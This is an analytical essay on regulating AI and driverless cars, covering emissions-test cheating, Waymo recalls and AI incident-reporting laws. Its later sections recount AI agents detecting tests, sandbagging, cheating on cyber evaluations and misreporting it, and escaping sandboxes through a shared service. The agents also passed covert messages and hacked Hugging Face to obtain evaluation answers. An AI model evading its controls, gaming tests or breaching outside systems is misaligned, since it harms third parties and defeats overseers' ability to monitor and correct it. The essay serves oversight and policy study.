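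Even a well-defined output rule can fail if the test doesn't resemble ordinary use. American regulators used to measure diesel cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, with a fixed pattern of driving. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned up the emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers found the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and in 2015 Volkswagen said that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had such software.

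The limit on emissions was a sensible output rule that regulators could keep, but they needed to measure emissions on the road, where they did harm. The EU has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

An AI company can do well on a test without any deception of this kind. China's standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again, but it does not clearly require the final test to use different questions. A model can learn to handle the wording in the bank and still fail when users phrase things differently. Monthly updates to the bank help only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

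Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, even though nobody has programmed them to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models can suspect they are being tested and that several of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways that recognising a test can distort the results. A model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

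Several models from China, which relies heavily on question banks, have also detected tests and changed their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that they did so when the Singapore laboratory Neo Research put them in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of awareness.

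China's content tests still have some value despite these results. A direct request for a racist joke looks much the same in a test as in ordinary use, so whether a model can recognise the test matters little. It matters more when testers invent a situation, for example to see whether an agent will leak a file when it appears to be unobserved. Testers can study the behaviours that worry people most only by inventing such situations.

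A model can also get the right result by breaking the rules. The AI Security Institute found that all five leading models in one set of cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. When testers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The Institute treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring software may have missed some cases. An official who looked only at the final score would have credited some of these models with skills they hadn't shown.

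Regulators can make tests more like ordinary use by keeping the questions secret, using the same website as the public and checking samples of real conversations. But secret tests are harder for a company to challenge, and real conversations contain private information. A technical limit on what an agent can do has an advantage here, because software that blocks the agent from sending a confidential file works whether or not the model detects a test.

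### When naming the harm works better

No comparable limit is available for sexual deepfakes. An image generator can undress someone in a photograph because it has learned what bodies look like and how to edit pictures, and it needs the same abilities for medical images, art and clothes shopping. Lawmakers could forbid developers to train on nude pictures, but this would harm legitimate uses and not affect models people have already downloaded. The European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

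Banning a specific harm was also quick. The ban began less than a year after the first Grok pictures, while the same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards were late. An official doesn't need a standard to recognise a site that digitally undresses women, and its owner can't plausibly claim to have misunderstood the law. Waiting for researchers to agree on the best safeguard would have left many more women without protection.

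Enforcement of the ban has been slow so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reports that ten nudification sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. Only one of them, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, as its Green party complained in a press release (Grüne, 2026). A few days is too short a time to judge a law, but providers had known the starting date since July.

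The violations are obvious but the people responsible are hard to reach, so more engineering knowledge would not solve this problem. Many of the sites are small and based outside the EU, so a large fine may mean little to their owners. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have their own duties, and search engines to drop every page of a site once authorities have seized its domain. Google or Visa could then cut off a site's visitors or income once an authority had decided the site was illegal, without having to judge its safeguards themselves.

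## Crash reports and recalls of driverless cars

American regulators can easily find the companies behind driverless cars, unlike the owners of undressing websites. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes that involve automated driving. This rule, the Standing General Order, is the longest-running reporting rule for AI. It doesn't forbid any design or way of driving. NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must recall the cars, which for software usually means sending them an update.

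### What companies have to report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

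NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car also counts as involved if it contributes to a collision between two others, for instance by braking suddenly. The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Companies therefore have little room to excuse a late report by arguing that they were still investigating.

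The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several requirements:

| Event | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while walking or cycling | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days for automated driving systems; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |
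| Any lesser crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or it hit something |
| No crashes in a month | Report saying so | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often took several days to begin following up. The new damage threshold mainly excludes crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to such crashes, but expects to learn little from the minor ones.

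The order is cheap by the standards of safety regulation. NHTSA expects about 9,574 submissions a year: 5,425 first reports on automated driving systems, 3,704 on Level 2 systems and 445 updates. It estimates that these will take the whole industry 19,208 hours, at a cost of about $2.4 million. The agency has reviewed "thousands" of reports since 2021, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), which gives no exact total.

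A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million because its first reports on a San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outside researcher would most need these items to work out the cause of a crash.

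### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of that report (Michigan Public, 2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district had counted 20 such cases by December from school bus camera footage (Community Impact, 2025). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

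No car hit anyone, so the General Order did not require Waymo to report any of this. NHTSA learned of the defect, one of the best known in a driverless car, from a television station rather than through the order, which is the longest-running reporting rule in AI.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include buses. This caused no trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

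Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall of 3,067 cars that it filed on 10 December required no further repairs. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall put Waymo's diagnosis on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

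The Austin district told NHTSA of five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), although some may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would do so, but Waymo kept its cars on the road.

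Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

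On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier Waymo recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

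Both statements could be true even if the fix helped a good deal. The update was completed eight weeks after the first known case, and the period after it was much longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that cars passed 20 buses in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. NHTSA has not published the numbers needed to tell whether the rate fell.

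### One behaviour, several causes

Waymo's update made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the road, which corrects one decision in one situation. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses, but does not say in its report whether the update also corrected the mistaken predictions. If it didn't, those predictions could still cause errors in other situations.

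The January case shows the opposite problem, since the same behaviour recurred for a reason that the update could not have addressed. Engineers could try to prevent both kinds of failure by forbidding the car to move while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the prediction software or the remote assistant concludes. This rule would resemble the fixed policies that stop an email agent from sending a confidential file. It would be less reliable, though, because software can identify a file with certainty, whereas a car has to recognise a stop arm from camera images, a task for which the car in January requested help.

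Waymo's later recalls also describe behaviours one at a time:

| Recall | What the cars did | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Update already complete |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | New limits on driving in bad weather and updated maps; final fix in development |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones and kept driving at speed | Limits on freeway driving; update in development |
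| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Fix in development |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand | Update reportedly already installed |

In all five cases, a temporary condition overrode the ordinary rules of the road. A flood, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand each temporarily closes a lane that is normally open. The cars may therefore share a deeper weakness in handling exceptions, but the recall documents don't establish that they do. The law requires a recall to remedy the defect that the company describes, but it doesn't require Waymo to look for a deeper weakness.

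Waymo recalled cars in June and again in November for very similar faults involving closed freeways, which raises doubts about this approach. In June, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. Waymo promised software that would detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

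### California closes the freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. Three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped its freeway trips across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas, including Phoenix and Miami.

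California could act quickly because Waymo needs a state permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the DMV can change the permit's terms. Officials had seen a dangerous behaviour several times, and they didn't need a crash or a diagnosis of the cause to remove the setting in which it occurred. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A company might similarly take away an email assistant's sending tool until someone works out why it leaks information.

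Waymo filed the two November recalls about a week later. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, and had no fix for it at the end of November. Four months before the recall over hand signals, the federal government had urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

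### Why crash counts can't rank companies

Fortune reported in November 2026 that, overall, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files under the General Order, so outsiders can check them. The figure for human drivers is less certain, because Waymo has to estimate it from crash records for the same areas and allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. An error in that estimate would change the percentage, but only an enormous one would erase the difference. There is much less evidence on deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average human driving would lead to only about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison.

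The 82% also averages over everything the cars do, so a fleet can have few injury crashes and still pass stopped school buses. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, since Waymo opened freeways to passengers fairly recently, so the figure gives little information about the freeway driving that California stopped.

The General Order alone could not produce such a comparison, because it doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Suppose company A reports 200 crashes in a year and company B reports 20. A looks ten times worse. But if A's cars drove 100 million miles and B's drove 2 million, then:

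- company A had 200 ÷ 100, or 2 crashes per million miles;
- company B had 20 ÷ 2, or 10 crashes per million miles.

B's rate is five times higher. Even this comparison could be misleading if A drove mainly on quiet suburban roads and B in a crowded city centre.

The counts also depend on how much each company knows about its cars' crashes. A robotaxi operator learns of nearly every crash from its cars' sensors. The maker of a Level 2 system may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes. The reporting thresholds also changed in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date could come from the new thresholds rather than safer driving.

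Several commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA declined, saying that the order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves the public relying on companies to publish their mileage voluntarily, and those with poor safety records have the least reason to do so.

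### From standards to recalls

Regulators rely on recalls more than Congress originally expected. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required a new federal agency, which became NHTSA, to write standards for features such as seat belts, brakes and steering columns, which every new car had to meet before sale. Most of these standards set a level of performance, though some in effect prescribed equipment. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency had largely given up writing ambitious standards by the mid-1970s and turned to recalls.

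They put much of the blame on the courts. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a standard that would have led to airbags, because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for tests to give consistent results. In 1978 another court blocked much of a standard on truck brakes because the agency had not shown that the new equipment was reliable in use. To defend a standard, engineers had to prove in advance that an unfamiliar technology would work in millions of vehicles.

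Recalls required far less proof. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, a court held that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. Judges were used to deciding whether a product had failed and who was responsible, but were much less comfortable deciding what all future cars should be like.

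Political pressure also favoured repairing dangerous cars over rules that changed every car. Under one version of the airbag standard, manufacturers could instead fit a device that stopped the car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it. The same law made manufacturers repair defects free of charge, which people welcomed.

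In 2024 NHTSA completed a standard on automatic emergency braking that was due to bind manufacturers from September 2029. In November 2026 the agency moved to give them two more years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. By then Waymo had filed five recalls in twelve months. A standard for driverless cars would be even harder to produce, because NHTSA would have to devise repeatable tests of how a car behaves around buses, floods and police officers.

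### Is the drift a mistake?

Mashaw and Harfst found little evidence that recalls made the roads much safer, because most crashes have nothing to do with a defective part and many owners never took a recalled car to a garage. A good standard, by contrast, protects people in every new car.

The last objection hardly applies to robotaxis. Waymo owns its cars and updated all 3,067 of them in under two weeks. The point about defective parts is weaker too, because software now does the driving and a recall can correct how it drives. When a product changes every few weeks, as Waymo's does, a regulator that acts on observed faults can also respond to problems that nobody writing a standard in 2020 would have anticipated, such as a car giving way too readily to a bus.

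But software also spreads mistakes quickly. The August 2025 release gave thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, whereas a worn brake fails in one car at a time. As with output rules, someone has to notice the problem, and the first known case may be a death. Austin's buses had cameras that many districts' buses lack. The regulator also tends to deal with each behaviour as it appears, so the company may never have to explain why its cars keep misjudging temporary closures.

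NHTSA can use both approaches. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was drafting requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, in response to such mishaps. These requirements would be closer to output rules than to structural ones, but companies would have to meet them in advance. The drafters can use recalls to list situations to test, and the January school-bus case suggests that they should test the remote assistants as well as the software.

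Better reports would make that list more complete. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected a duty to report near misses because of the extra burden. Reporting every hard stop in millions of miles of driving would be a heavy burden, but reporting only a few kinds of serious violation, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road, would be much less work. Waymo's monitoring had recorded the first school-bus case on 22 September 2025, so the company would only have had to send in the record. NHTSA plans to turn the General Order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation, and could add a duty to report these violations then.

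## AI incident-reporting laws and the test-environment breaches of 2026

In May 2026 American road-safety regulators declined to make companies report near misses by driverless cars. Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in tested the first laws that require AI developers to report incidents. Nobody was injured, and California officials said the breach fell below their state's reporting threshold. It was reportable in the European Union, which defines an incident differently.

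### What triggers a report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

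Three of the law's four kinds of incident require harm. The fourth requires only behaviour. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

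New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its list of incidents is very similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. One of them, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. All its reporting triggers require harm, if breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights count as harm. It has little effect yet because the July 2026 amendment delayed it, like Article 15, until December 2027 or August 2028.

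Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. It also makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt.

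| Rule | Event | Needs harm? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury | Yes | 15 days (California), 72 hours (New York) |
| California and New York | Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury | Yes | As above |
| California and New York | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | As above |
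| California and New York | Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | No | As above |
| EU, Article 73 and code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU, Article 73 and code of practice | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU, Article 73 and code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes | 15 days |
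| EU, code of practice only | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | A breach, but no injury | 5 days |

### How a test turned into a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training that began in May on several research models the company did not plan to release. The models' agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can affect. OpenAI had turned off internet access and communication between agents in many of these sandboxes, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. The agents found ways to leave one another messages there and to reach the internet.

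The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff fixed some of the service's flaws and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Over the following days they got into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

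The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks a model to attack vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the marking software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

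*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites figures from the evaluation group METR that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and declined to take part.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, notified the company, and disclosed OpenAI's role on 21 July.

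### Structural causes and the models' conduct

OpenAI's account gives causes of several kinds, each with its own repair:

| Cause | Kind | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly separate agents could all write to one service, which had a route to the internet | Structure | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised service does not open the internet or other internal networks |
| Safeguards for customers, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning, did not cover these tests | Structure | Monitoring of all training and tests in which models of a certain capability use tools |
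| A team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know their significance | Management | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |
| Agents cheated and would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible | Conduct | Training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping |
| Agents used forbidden channels and adopted one another's goals | Conduct | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |

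A test environment with no route to the outside would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do. This is the best argument for a structural rule in this case, but the rule would need careful wording. If an inspector had asked in June whether the sandboxes had internet access, OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it was off for many of them. The route out ran through a service that the designers trusted. McCann gives a similar example, in which an agent's filter covers only email and data leaves through an unchecked browser. An inspector would have to ask for a list of every system the agents can reach, and then of everything those systems can reach.

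The models' conduct also made a large difference. After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company designed this test itself, after the fact. Even if the figure is right, it offers limited comfort when many agents are running. Suppose that one agent in ten would otherwise attack an outside system. A hundredfold reduction makes it one in 1,000. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one attacks is

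1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

One may be enough, because agents that share a message board can pass on what they discover.

Monitoring might have stopped the attack too. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors during the investigation by studying these same events, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

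Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked for a review of only the events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May, the July outage or the discovery on 19 July. The independent evidence is therefore much better on how the agents behaved than on how the company missed that behaviour, for which the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

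OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A report due within days will often contain the first diagnosis, so an authority that wants to know the cause also needs a later report.

### Why California and the EU treated the breach differently

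*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. The breach clearly did not meet three of the law's four triggers. Nobody died or was injured, and Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited, so there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the breach meets the trigger for deception. ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack vulnerable software, and it was not designed to make models evade OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would support a claim that the catastrophic risk had risen. But the trigger also requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. An agent that breaks through a control and leaves the evidence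 in the logs has disobeyed its developer without obviously deceiving anyone. The officials' reading is therefore defensible, but it has the odd result that the law may not cover a model that openly ignores its developer, even though it covers one that lies.

Lawmakers in both states had earlier considered a broader test for reporting. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed similar wording in 2025, before amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's list. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have met the broader test. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower test was a mistake.

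OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The most direct reason it was reportable is that, under the code of practice, an intrusion into another company's servers is a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

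Two gaps in the EU rules could let a similar breach go unreported or be reported later. First, the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and it is less clear how they apply to a model its developer uses only internally. An internal model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's commercial line, also took part. Second, the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A breach by one of Meta's models would therefore fall under Article 55, which is worded more loosely and sets no five-day limit.

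The reporting deadlines hardly mattered in July, because OpenAI had gone public by 21 July. If the time runs from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. The more important delay was the six weeks between late May, when a team first saw an agent with internet access it shouldn't have had, and the attack. None of these deadlines starts until someone recognises that an incident has occurred.

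### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that three companies were affected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) lists four incidents, including one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

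Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Disconnecting the tests would have prevented the incidents without any change to the models. Anthropic still judged the conduct misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which suggests that SB 53's trigger for deception would not have applied.

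The instructions make the models' conduct harder to judge than that of OpenAI's agents. If an employer tells a worker that a building is a film set and the worker breaks a real window, the employer is at fault. The worker is also partly at fault if there were clear signs that the building was real. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but continued anyway.

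### The American guidance on control incidents

In October 2026 the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the advice the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests.

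The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise limits its operator has set, either on the task or to preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. The actions do not have to affect any outsider. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The actions of OpenAI's agents would easily qualify as control incidents, and may have qualified as early as May, when one agent reached the internet.

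The definition does not require harm or deception, so it covers far more than SB 53. It is also much closer to how engineers see the problem, because they can compare what an agent did with what its operator permitted. But the limits can be "implicit" as well as explicit, and two companies may disagree about what an unwritten limit was.

Several of the recommended controls are structural:

- Give each agent access only to the data, systems and tools that its task requires, a principle called least privilege.
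- Restrict network access to a strict allowlist where possible, so that the agent can reach listed destinations and nothing else, and send the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Use test infrastructure once and then discard it, and limit communication between agents to intended channels.
- Look for places where agents could leave material behind or communicate without permission.
- Build ways to stop an agent quickly.

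An allowlist alone might not have prevented the July breach. The agents were supposed to reach OpenAI's shared software service, so it would probably have been on the list. The advice to search for unauthorised communication across internal and external systems addresses this gap better, because it makes a company examine how an agent could use a permitted service. The agencies also tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

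The rest of the guidance covers detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies should collect, keep and analyse evidence as the first step in finding a root cause, and should verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. CyberScoop reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this had become normal practice at frontier companies because their tests produce more data than people can read.

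### When the instruction comes from a stranger

A footnote to the definition excludes prompt injection. If an agent follows an adversary's hidden instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

If hidden text in a stranger's email makes the office assistant send out the merger file, an adversary directed the action, so sending the file does not make this a control incident. It is still a cybersecurity incident under NIST's existing definition, because it jeopardised the confidentiality of information.

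Now suppose there is no hidden text. The assistant finds the merger file while answering a client, decides the client would find it useful, and attaches it against company policy. Nobody told it to, so the same leak is probably a control incident. The file, the permissions and the missing approval step are identical in both cases. Least privilege, or a rule that confidential files can't go to new addresses without approval, would have prevented both leaks.

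The same distinction applies to near misses. If the mail server rejects the message, the second case may count as a control near miss, but the first probably does not, because even a successful leak would not have been a control incident.

The exclusion is sensible because researchers need a count without attacks by people to measure how often agents exceed their instructions on their own, and companies already have procedures for attacks. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which start with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which happen to a system or its data. A company that files the email leak as a cybersecurity incident may therefore describe the stolen file in detail and say little about why the assistant could send it.

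The distinction can also be hard to apply. In the first days after a leak, investigators may not know whether a hidden instruction existed, particularly if someone has deleted the email. In the Hugging Face case, one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on the company's systems, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first was acting on instructions. The agencies mostly avoid this problem by allowing "one or more" agents in a single incident, so investigators can treat the whole group as the source. That would be harder if the two agents belonged to different companies.

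The agencies have not described the concept consistently either. In a press release about the same guidance, NSA (2026) defines control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent" and gives data exfiltration as an example. By that definition, both leaks are control incidents, because the employee never wanted the file sent. A company could avoid the problem by recording what prompted the action in each incident and which limit on the agent was missing.

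### What federal law requires

US law imposes no general duty to tell the federal government about dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella explain that other laws cover some cases. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misleads people about safety. These laws apply only when there is a consequence or a false statement, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it.

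Federal officials had started work on a process for handling AI incidents before the July breach. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, described the administration's aim of adding AI to existing incident-response plans. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at the same workshop, distinguished incident reporting (a formal notice to a designated authority) from information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments). The October guidance includes voluntary practices for notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

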